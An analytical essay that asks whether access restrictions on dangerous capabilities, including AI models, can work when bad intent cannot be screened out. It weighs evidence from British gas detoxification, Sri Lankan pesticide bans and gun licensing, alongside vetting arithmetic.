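# Can restricting access to dangerous capabilities work when bad intent cannot be prevented?

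## The argument for restricting access and the assumptions it needs

An access restriction is a rule or barrier that limits who can obtain or use a dangerous capability, whatever they intend. A dangerous capability is any material, tool, skill or service that lets its holder do serious harm, such as a gun, enriched uranium, a pathogen, or expert help from an AI model. Most of these are dual use, meaning they have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, so governments seldom ban them outright. Instead, they license buyers, check backgrounds, keep registers and classify information. AI companies have started to do something similar. Their models normally have safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, that stop them from helping with certain tasks. In 2026, several developers ran verified access programmes, which relaxed those safeguards only for users whose identity and purpose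 the developers had checked.

The reasoning behind such measures is older than AI, and criminologists know a version of it as situational crime prevention. It runs in four steps:

1. Serious deliberate harm needs both intent and ability, in the same person or group.
2. No society can reliably detect or remove every harmful intent.
3. Society can limit ability, at least for some kinds of harm.
4. So society should limit ability.

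Few people would dispute the first two steps. The argument depends mainly on the third, and even if that step is true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a restriction also burdens everyone who wanted the capability for a good reason. Restriction is also not the normal way of dealing with people who mean harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, observe that law enforcement mostly finds and punishes crimes after the fact. They note many exceptions, including the treaty controls on chemical weapons and their precursors, and the "geofences" that makers build into commercial drones to keep them out of certain airspace. The argument therefore has to show why a given capability should be an exception.

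### Impulse and mass murder

The everyday form of the argument is about impulse. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, points out that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores do not put them on the shelf because we want some friction between a bad thought and an act. Miessler, who writes about computer security, wants popular AI models to provide the same friction. If someone asks for help killing a spouse, the model should decline and ask what is going on. He concedes that models without such limits will exist, and claims only that they "shouldn't be the norm, for billions of people on Earth".

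This is a modest claim. It assumes only that some people who meet an obstacle will give up, so friction can help even if many others get past it. The claim fits a little awkwardly with Miessler's other wish, for open models at least as good as any closed one, because anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and a determined user can remove its default refusals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about that determined user. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning, some 25 years earlier, that new technologies might give individuals the destructive power that once required a state. Amodei reasons that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, so the danger from lone individuals stays small while only a few highly trained people have the ability. He also suggests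 that the two may be negatively correlated, because a person capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, become famous because they are so unusual.

AI could break this pattern by giving what Amodei calls a "disturbed loner" the skills of a trained virologist. He worries less about a model reciting facts than about it patiently guiding someone over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a person who cannot fix a computer alone.

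Amodei's evidence that ability and motive are negatively correlated is weak. He offers a handful of well-known cases, but a would-be mass murderer who lacked the ability would never have become well known. He partly acknowledges this problem in a footnote on the finding that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If a successful attack demands high ability, he replies, then successful attackers will have high ability even where ability and motive are negatively correlated. That is right, but it also means that we cannot infer from successful attackers which way the correlation runs. Amodei's case does not depend on the correlation, however. If ability and motive were independent, few people would have both as long as the ability was rare, and spreading the ability would still increase their number.

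The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may choose not to. The work would take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience; the attacker might well be infected; and a disease can't be aimed only at the people one hates, nor does it fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, ideological terrorists are often patient, and the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. Miessler considers a restriction useful friction even if people occasionally get round it, whereas for Amodei one such case might be the catastrophe.

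### How the argument entered AI policy

AI researchers first faced this problem when deciding what to publish. In the early 2020s a laboratory with a powerful new model could release the files for anyone to download or keep them to itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that selective publication could not solve the problem, because software is "how to" information, and users either know too little to run the system or know enough to do whatever they like with it. His example is a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive output. The chatbot was unusable until users found a replacement for the missing code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Information is also easy to pass on, and nobody can take it back.

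Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the tool without releasing the information behind it. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an interface. The developer then applies two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company offered only through such an interface. Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers can also narrow or withdraw access if a model turns out to do serious damage.

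An obvious complaint is that restricting access concentrates power in the companies that control it. Shevlane answers that governments could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. He also questions whether open release spreads power at all, since it lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The second reply is good. The first describes what governments might do, but at the time OpenAI was deciding for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit.

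*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, considers when restricting access does more good than harm. It divides misuse into a chain of three stages and illustrates them with fake pornographic images of real people. A company can prevent its image generator from producing sexual images (the capability stage), social media platforms can detect the pictures and stop them from spreading (harm mitigation), and courts can punish the person who made them (response). Anderljung and Hazell prefer the two later stages where possible, because those who act later know more about what a particular person did and can leave everyone else alone. An early restriction also affects legitimate users, so they argue that it is most justified when the potential harm is especially large, when measures at the later stages do not work well enough, and when the restriction can be targeted so that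 legitimate users hardly notice. A 2025 journal version, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel's *Protecting society from AI misuse*, keeps these conditions and cites the screening of DNA orders as a restriction on an ingredient other than AI.

They also put the balance, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, into a formula. In words, it multiplies

- the number of misuses divided by the number of uses,
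- the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use,
- the share of misuses that the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, and
- its average effect on the misuses it catches divided by its average effect on the uses.

The case for restricting access gets stronger as the product increases. If bad actors are very rare, the first ratio is tiny, and only enormous harm per misuse or very precise targeting can justify restriction.

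By 2025 Google DeepMind had adopted this argument as its strategy against misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to keep bad actors "from getting enough access to dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm". The methods include limiting dangerous models to vetted groups of users and protecting the model files against theft.

### The six assumptions

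"Society can limit ability" contains several claims. A pharmacy that keeps a strong opioid behind the counter illustrates them.

Restricting access requires a *bottleneck*, something scarce that the harm depends on and that someone can withhold. A pharmacist can withhold opioids because customers cannot make them at home. Restricting something people can easily get elsewhere, such as table salt, would achieve nothing.

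*Vetting* means checking people before granting access, to tell legitimate users from dangerous ones. Pharmacies do this by requiring a prescription. It is difficult with AI because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus in the same words. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that developers ask for proof of identity or a professional certificate before a model answers questions in sensitive categories. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He admits that the developer would hold records linking named people to their questions, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates might lose out. The paper's title is too confident, because a certificate shows that someone has a legitimate job, and an approved insider,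 a person who passes vetting and then misuses the access, has one too. Amodei's list of capable attackers includes Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who, he writes, seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001.

The argument also assumes limited *substitution*, which happens when a person refused one means turns to another that is about as harmful. A pharmacist who turns away customers without a prescription protects nobody if they all buy heroin nearby instead.

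*Coverage* is the share of suppliers, countries and routes that the restriction reaches. A pharmacy's strict checks make little difference if five others in town are lax. Strictness can also cost a supplier money, which gives the others a reason to stay lax. Anthropic runs a classifier that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, as a second line of defence when users get around a model's other safeguards (jailbreaking). Amodei puts its cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Some rivals have no such classifier, and nothing required any company to keep one at the time he wrote.

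*Containment* means keeping the restricted thing from being copied, stolen, leaked or independently remade. AI needs much stricter containment than a medicine does, because a patient who resells her opioids soon runs out of pills, while a model file can be copied without limit. The policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that containment of AI can last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes the gap between the most advanced models and those that have already spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. She thinks restriction can delay the problem but not solve it, so its value depends on how people use the delay.

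Some people will get past any restriction, so the argument also needs *tolerable failure*, the assumption that the harm they do is small enough for society to bear. A forged prescription might lead to an overdose, which is terrible for a family but not a reason to stop using pharmacies to control access to drugs. For AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for setting limits on misuse by expected harm, roughly the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size. The estimate would consider how the model is released as well as what it can do, so the same model could be acceptable if its users are vetted but not if anyone can download it.

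### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if the first assumption failed completely. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have followed if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

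Secrecy is the first thing to try, but it soon fails. In Bostrom's story, the discoverer, Leo Szilard, must persuade other physicists not to publish. Few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the US government then closed every university physics department, idle students and professors would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently.

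The government could instead try to eliminate the ingredients, but metal is too basic to civilisation to remove. If glass were banned, pieces of it would remain for years, and some people would hide their batteries before the police could seize them. Even in his optimistic version of the scenario, Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed and the survivors to live under harsh punishments and constant surveillance.

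No other assumption on the list can make up for the missing bottleneck. There is no point at which to vet people, and full coverage would mean controlling every window in the world. Changing people's motives would not be enough either, because Bostrom thinks that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way. His remedy is preventive policing through very intensive surveillance, and he says little about its dangers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look just as hard for new disadvantages. Hanson also noted that Bostrom never claims that our world is vulnerable in this way.

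Bostrom thinks restriction can help, and he calls limits on materials and equipment a great way to reduce some threats. He also allows that a new technology might need specialised equipment and training for its first few years. During that time, closer screening of laboratory staff could keep it from destructive people while others prepare more lasting defences.

Bostrom also considers a harder case, in which a bomb takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The two weapons are equally hard to make and differ only in how much harm a successful group can do.

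### A hundred people in a billion

In a hypothetical population of a billion people, 100 want to cause mass harm. (Bostrom's guess would give more than 1,000.) If one person in 1,000 has the ability, and ability is independent of intent, the expected number with both is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, so most likely nobody has both. If a new technology gives everyone the ability, all 100 have both.

If access is now restricted and vetting wrongly admits 5% of the 100 dangerous applicants, five get access and 95 are refused. If 20% of those refused find a substitute, that adds another 19, so 24 of the 100 could still do what they wanted.

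For ordinary crime, this is a great success. If the 100 were burglars who each did about the same amount of damage, the restriction would have prevented 76% of the burglaries, which few crime policies could achieve.

The relevant figure for catastrophe is the chance that at least one person succeeds in an attack. The table shows that chance for two assumed probabilities that any one willing and able person succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent.

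| | Expected number willing and able | Chance of at least one attack if each succeeds 1% of the time | The same if each succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is rare | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Everyone has the ability | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Ability is restricted | 24 | 21% | 92% |

If attacks nearly always fail, the restriction cuts the danger by two thirds, which is well worth having. If one attack in ten succeeds, the restriction barely matters. Either way, it doesn't bring back the safety of the world in which ability was rare. Cutting the number of dangerous people with the ability from 100 to 0.1 would mean that vetting errors and substitution together let through only one in 1,000. A substitution rate of 20% makes that impossible, however good the vetting is.

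Bostrom similarly estimated that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from an "easy nukes" technology by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with such a technology. It could be one, hundreds, or many more. If each power of ten is about as likely as the next, halving the number of willing people makes a difference in only a small part of that range. The same reasoning applies to restricting access. On the range that Bostrom's figures imply, a cut from 100 people to 24 would lower the risk by about 10 to 20%.

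If the vetting also wrongly turns away 5% of legitimate users, it refuses about 50 million people to stop 76. For the restriction to be worthwhile under Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff, each attack prevented must matter about 660,000 times as much as each legitimate use lost. An attack that kills thousands could easily matter that much, unlike a burglary. The harms that best justify turning away legitimate users are therefore also the ones for which a restriction that misses some attackers is least reassuring.

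Defences can ease this bind, because the number of able attackers is only one part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Across the paper's nine models of cyberattack, no single quantity accounts for most of what AI adds to the risk. Defences that lower the chance of success and the damage can make 24 attackers bearable when that number would otherwise be too many. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping pace in computer security. He has much less hope for biology, where a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccines and treatment all need organising. If he is right, a restriction that leaks as much as this one could be good enough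 for hacking tools but not for pathogens.

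## Household gas and pesticides, and whether people switch to other means

The 20% substitution rate in that example was illustrative. Real rates are hard to measure because a new restriction often comes with new penalties, policing or publicity, which may also change what people want to do. The clearest evidence comes from suicide. In Britain and later in Sri Lanka, a common means became far less dangerous or much harder to get nationwide, while people's reasons for wanting to die stayed the same. Researchers could then check whether deaths by other means rose.

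### Britain's gas supply

Until the 1960s, most British homes used toxic gas made from coal. The gas industry then turned to cheaper oil-based processes and later to natural gas from the North Sea, and the supply became steadily less toxic until it was no longer toxic at all. The industry made these changes to save money and secure its supplies. Preventing suicide played no part in the decision, so the timing of the changes did not depend on the number of suicides, as the timing of a prevention campaign might.

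Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35% between 1963 and 1975, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides were still increasing in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

An earlier study, Kreitman's *The coal gas story* (1976), examined British suicide figures for 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group as the gas became less toxic. Kreitman checked whether the fall merely reflected changes in how deaths were recorded, by looking at a revision of the international classification of causes of death and at the figures for accidents. He concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely. But he found that suicides by other means had generally increased, in some groups a great deal.

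Lester reports in *Controlling Crime Facilitators* that gas suicides in England and Wales fell from 2,637 in 1958 to eight in 1977, while suicides by all other means rose from 2,661 to 3,936. If every additional death by other means was a case of switching, then nearly half of the people whom safer gas might have saved died anyway.

The true share is probably much lower, because most of the increase in deaths by other means came before most of the fall in gas deaths. By 1963 deaths by other means had already risen by more than 700, while gas deaths had fallen by only about 300. Over the next 12 years gas deaths fell by about 2,300 and deaths by other means rose by about 300, or roughly one for every eight fewer gas deaths.

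Something else might have reduced suicide in those years. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* counts against an improving economy as the explanation, because unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicide fell, contrary to earlier British experience. Suicides by means other than gas did rise with unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 from 1955 to 1980, so perhaps economic hardship increased those deaths and safer gas had little to do with it. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since any two things that both rise over 25 years will correlate, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect.

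Better care explains the pattern no better than a stronger economy does. Kreitman judged that neither psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced it. Services that reached people in despair should have reduced suicides by every means, but suicides by means other than gas were rising.

The results from other countries are more mixed. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons, including the change to safer gas in 14 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries where a change could be calculated, but total suicide rates rose by 12% in West Germany, 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium over the periods studied.

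Switching alone cannot explain these apparent failures, because it cannot raise the total. If everyone who would have used gas had turned to something else, the total would have stayed level, so some other cause must have been pushing suicide up. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* (1989) argues that in Scotland and the Netherlands, a rise in other suicides happened to coincide with the change in the gas supply and masked its benefit. Gas had also been a much less common means in these countries, accounting for about a fifth of Dutch suicides and an eighth of West German ones, so there was less to gain. Still, some people may have switched. Lester found evidence of this when he reanalysed the Dutch figures, but none in Scotland.

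Across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines, Lim and colleagues found no significant relationship between the fall in deaths by the restricted poison and the change in deaths by other means. They take this as a sign that the changes in deaths by other means were coincidental, but I would be wary of relying on that inference.

The suicide rate by other means often rose or fell by two deaths per 100,000 for unrelated reasons. The typical restriction prevented only about one death per 100,000, so a good deal of switching could go unnoticed.

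### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Sri Lanka restricted pesticides deliberately. Its suicide rate rose from 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, among the highest in the world. Pesticides, which many small farmers kept at home, accounted for roughly 80% of suicides in the mid-1990s. The government banned the most toxic products in stages, with the main bans in 1984, 1995, 1998 and 2008 to 2011.

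By 2005 the rate had halved to 24. A 2007 study by David Gunnell and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues summarise, reported 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the ten years before. According to *Policymaking 'under the radar'*, a history of the bans, the decline followed pesticide regulation more closely than it followed employment, divorce, civil conflict or total pesticide use.

After the 1995 ban, another insecticide took over the market and caused many deaths until the government banned it in 1998. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides … Result in Reduced Agricultural Output?* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) describes this episode and reports that, at hospitals in one province, the number of people who arrived with pesticide poisoning did not fall after the bans, but the number who died of it did. Many people evidently turned to whatever pesticide was still available,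 and more of them survived.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to study the last round of pesticide bans. Between 2011 and 2015 the overall suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000. The rate for pesticides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other means rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, which suggests that very few people switched.

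A comparison with earlier trends is less flattering. Knipe and colleagues projected the trends of 2001 to 2010 forward and estimated that 2015 had 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected, but 394 more by other means. A separate estimate for all suicides, which need not match the difference between those two, gave 495 fewer deaths, a reduction of 14%. The extent of switching therefore depends heavily on the comparison, in Sri Lanka as in Britain:

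| | Fall in deaths by the restricted means | Rise in deaths by other means | Rise as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1958–1977 | 2,629 | 1,275 | 48% |
| England and Wales, 1963–1975 | about 2,300 | about 300 | about 13% |
| Sri Lanka, 2011–2015, per 100,000 people | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Sri Lanka, 2015, compared with the earlier trend | 937 | 394 | 42% |

These shares measure switching only indirectly, because nobody can tell which of the people who died by other means would otherwise have used gas or pesticides. But the totals fell in both countries, and even if the highest share is right, switching offset less than half of the benefit.

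Medical care is a more serious rival explanation in Sri Lanka than in Britain, since better transport and treatment would also reduce deaths without reducing poisonings. Knipe and colleagues argue that general improvements in care were unlikely to cause so abrupt a change, but the change was spread over several years. Pesticide suicides were 10% below the trend in 2011 and 51% below it by 2015. Either a phased ban or steadily improving hospitals could explain that pattern.

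Knipe and colleagues also warn against relying on evidence from one country. In South Korea, pesticide suicides halved within two years of a ban, and suicides by other means fell slightly. In India, suicides by other means increased rapidly while pesticide suicides declined. The most recent overview, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues' *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), covers 20 reviews and finds that pesticide bans reduced total suicide rates by between 7% and 45% in the better studies. It also reports some switching to other means after changes to gas supplies, and it rates 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

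Some agronomists and the pesticide industry had warned that bans would hurt farming. Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's yields with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and looked separately at rice and 13 vegetable crops. They found no drop in yields after the 1995 and 1998 bans and no sudden rise in the cost of growing rice. They could not have detected small losses, but the two insecticides banned in 1995 had been among the most widely used in the country, so a large loss should have been visible.

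The agriculture ministry, which coordinated the bans, protected farmers by making sure they had an affordable alternative for each crop. British households likewise went on cooking and heating with the new gas. Both countries removed the danger without losing the benefits, so the restrictions placed little burden on legitimate users. Under Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff, such restrictions are easy to justify.

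### The lesson for crime

Clarke and Mayhew were criminologists who studied suicide to settle an argument about crimes such as burglary and car theft. They favoured situational crime prevention, which their 1988 paper describes as systematically and permanently managing or redesigning the environment to reduce the opportunities for a very specific crime and make it seem riskier to offenders. A car alarm is an example. Critics replied that a thief who cannot steal cars will mug people instead. Criminologists call this displacement, and it is hard to confirm or rule out because nobody knows what crimes the thief would otherwise have committed.

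Studying suicide avoided this difficulty, since almost every death is recorded whatever the means. It also seemed a demanding test, because most people think suicide results from a deep and settled wish. If removing an opportunity could prevent suicide, removing opportunities ought to prevent ordinary crime too, "most of which seems less deeply motivated".

The inference works for much ordinary crime, but it accounts only for how strong a motive is, not how long it lasts. A suicidal crisis can be overwhelming and still pass quickly. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a review, explains that restriction helps because crises are usually short and an obstacle may delay an attempt until the danger has passed. People also tend to prefer a particular means. Lester reports that many people, when asked, say they would consider only one, and he suggests that having to use a less preferred means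 may be enough to deter them.

### Brief crises and long plans

A planned attack differs on both counts. Someone who has spent months preparing to kill others can wait out a delay, and may use it to look for alternatives. He may also care more about the harm than about how he causes it. The evidence from gas and pesticides therefore supports Miessler's case for friction, which concerns people acting on a bad impulse. It gives very little support to the hope that restrictions would stop the patient attacker Amodei fears, and the modest rates of switching in Britain and Sri Lanka are a poor guide to how likely he is to switch.

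Even those modest rates would be too high for catastrophic harm. The lowest figure in the table above is 50 times the one in 1,000 needed to restore the safety of a world where few people are able to cause such harm. Britain's change in household gas was a public health success even though more than 3,600 people in England and Wales still died by suicide in 1975, because each life saved counted on its own.

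Suppliers also helped, because gas companies and pesticide makers had no interest in serving people who wanted to die. Makers of illegal drugs, by contrast, look for new ingredients when they lose the old ones. Lim and colleagues attribute the success of the gas changes partly to their speed and total coverage, since the new supply reached every connected home. Rules on car exhaust fumes worked less reliably because they applied only to new cars.

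Neither country had to decide whom to trust, because the gas became safe for everybody and nobody, including farmers, could buy the banned pesticides. Some governments instead let approved users keep a dangerous pesticide, but Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than these occupational licences did. After Britain began requiring a licence for one concentrated product in 1972, annual suicides involving it rose from between five and ten to 30 by 1977. Finland had more success licensing another product, and the suicide rate from it fell by about four fifths between 1959 and 1973.

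## Gun licensing and the problem of picking out dangerous people

Few governments would ban guns for everyone, because farmers use them to shoot pests and many other people hunt or shoot targets. Most governments license gun owners instead, so officials have to decide whom to trust. This makes guns a much better test of vetting than gas or pesticides.

### How a licence works

The rules differ between countries, but the stages are similar. An applicant first tells the police why he wants a gun. Australia requires a "genuine reason", such as hunting, sport or farm work, but not self-defence, according to Straight Arrow News' *Australia has strict gun laws*. The licence covers only certain types of gun. New South Wales has five categories with increasingly strict conditions, and the owner needs a separate permit for each gun.

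The police then check the applicant's background. In Britain, an enquiry officer looks at criminal records and police intelligence, writes to the applicant's doctor and speaks to a referee who knows him. Federal law in the United States requires much less. A licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI, which normally responds within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer can complete the sale. Federal law does not require private sellers to run a check, though 21 states require one for most private handgun sales, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*.

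Some places also make buyers wait before they can collect a gun. The wait gives the police more time to check the buyer and allows time for a crisis to pass. Restricting gas and pesticides saved lives in this second way. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, reports moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides.

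Storage rules require a gun owner to lock his gun away from children, burglars and anyone else the police have not checked. His licence also expires, so the police can check him again when he renews it. A British shotgun certificate, for example, lasts five years. If he does something alarming in the meantime, the police can revoke the licence and seize the gun. A register of who owns which guns makes this much easier.

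### Australia after Port Arthur

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded by banning rapid-fire rifles and shotguns and buying them back. They also introduced new requirements for licensing, registration, storage and training. According to *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010), the buyback removed more than 650,000 guns, about a fifth of the country's stock. In surveys, the share of households with a gun fell from 15% in 1992 to 8% in 2000.

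The clearest change was in mass shootings. Australia had 13 shootings in which a gunman killed at least five people in the 18 years up to 1996, and none in the next 20 years, according to a 2016 study reported by Macquarie University. Simon Chapman (2026), who led the study, puts the odds of such a gap arising by chance at about one in 200,000. He counts two mass shootings since the reforms, a family killing in Western Australia and the Bondi Beach attack of 2025. His calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the gun laws from the effects of other changes in the same years.

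Researchers still disagree about how far the reforms reduced ordinary gun deaths. Firearm suicides fell by 65% between 1995 and 2006 and firearm homicides by 59%. But homicides without a gun also fell by 59%, so something else must have been making Australia safer. In the 2016 study, gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the reforms and by 5% a year afterwards, but suicides and homicides by other means also went from rising by 2.1% a year to falling by 1.4%. Chapman's team saw no sign that killers had switched to other weapons, but could not tell whether the gun laws had caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

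Leigh and Neill tried to avoid this problem by comparing states. If the buyback saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen most where people handed in the most guns. They estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for firearm homicide was about as large but less precise.

A later study, Duenow and Connelly's *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides* (2023), found a much smaller effect. It compared Australia with a "synthetic Australia", a weighted average of other countries that matched Australia's gun deaths before 1996. After the reforms, Australia had about 77 fewer firearm suicides and 35 fewer firearm homicides a year than the synthetic version, scaled to today's population. The suicide gap is only about 15% of the 1995 rate. Spain made up over 80% of the homicide comparison,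 which looks fragile, but the result hardly changed when Duenow and Connelly left Spain out. They also found some evidence that people switched to other means.

Other researchers found no effect. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) compared trends from 1961 to 2015 and could not detect any additional fall in gun deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), its researchers thought an earlier set of gun laws, from 1991, had probably done more. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for a sudden break in the figures and found no large effect. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center (2011) replied that such a test can easily miss a gradual change, and that the buyback was spread over two calendar years. That objection is fair, but it is harder to explain away the finding of *Declines in the Lethality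 of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline in Suicide* that suicide attempts with guns began to fall before the buyback started.

*The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021), RAND's review of the dispute, finds the evidence strongest for firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but doubts whether the reforms caused the fall in firearm suicides. Even a large effect would be little evidence of whether vetting works, because the ban, the buyback and the new licensing rules arrived together, and the ban on rapid-fire guns applied to safe and dangerous owners alike.

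### Connecticut and Missouri

Changes to the law in two American states allow a more direct test. Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri repealed a similar rule in 2007. If permits prevent killings, gun deaths should have fallen in Connecticut and risen in Missouri.

Connecticut's licensing law appears to have reduced firearm homicide, and Missouri's repeal of its own law appears to have increased it, but estimates of the size of these effects vary. An early study compared Connecticut up to 2005 with a synthetic Connecticut built from other states. It found a 40% reduction in firearm homicide, according to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, and a simpler comparison in the same study found a smaller one. In *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States*, McCourt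 and colleagues (2020) followed both states to 2017. They estimated a 28% reduction in Connecticut and a 47% increase in Missouri after the repeal. The Missouri estimate was about twice the 23% that Webster and colleagues had found in 2014 with data up to 2010.

A longer study period gives more data but also more time for other events to affect the results. Killings in St Louis, for example, rose sharply after 2014, and nobody knows how many of them resulted from the repeal of the permit law. A synthetic state can also diverge from the real one before any law changes. In *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult Suicides by Firearms*, non-firearm suicides among young adults were already higher in Missouri than in synthetic Missouri in 2006, the year before the repeal.

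Permits may work better than background checks alone. Michael Siegel, a professor of public health, told Medical Xpress (2024) that requiring a permit was the most effective policy a state could enact, and that his findings "cast doubt" on the campaign for universal background checks. Two earlier studies suggested that such checks work mainly in states that also require permits.

RAND rates the evidence for each kind of law as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. In 2020 it found limited evidence that permits reduce suicides, and in 2024 it added limited evidence on mass shootings, as The Trace (2024), a news site about guns, reported. In the final edition, based on a review of 207 studies, RAND (2026) is more confident than before that permits may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the rating is still only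 "limited", whereas background checks by licensed dealers are rated "moderate".

This does not contradict Siegel, because the grades measure how good the evidence is, and a law could have a large effect that few studies have examined. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that the effects of gun laws are hard to estimate because there are only 50 states to compare, and homicides and mass shootings are rare enough for chance to hide a real effect. It seems more likely than not that permits save some lives, but it is unclear how many.

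### Ten dangerous people in a million

Most gun homicides are not massacres, so a permit law could reduce gun homicides and still do little to stop a mass killer. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a million people apply for a gun licence, ten of them intend to commit a massacre, and the police use a check that catches 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. That is probably more accurate than any real check could be.

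| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous applicants | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 harmless applicants | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

The check does a lot of good, cutting the share of dangerous people from one in 100,000 applicants to one in 990,000 licence holders. But only nine of the roughly 10,000 people refused were dangerous, or about one in 1,100, so anyone who met a refused applicant would be right to assume that he was harmless.

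A better check would help less than one might expect. Catching 99% of dangerous applicants instead of 90% would stop at most one more person, because only one is left, and the police would still refuse 10,000 harmless people. If wrongful refusals fell tenfold, the police would still turn away 1,000 harmless people to stop nine dangerous ones. For even half of the refusals to be correct, the check could wrongly refuse only about one harmless applicant in 111,000.

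The police could instead check everyone who fails the first check again, more closely. If the second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would clear all but 100 of the 10,000 harmless people. It would probably also clear one of the nine dangerous people, who would get a licence along with the one the first check missed. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both checks would rely on much the same police and medical records. A dangerous applicant with a clean record would also pass the first check and so never face the second.

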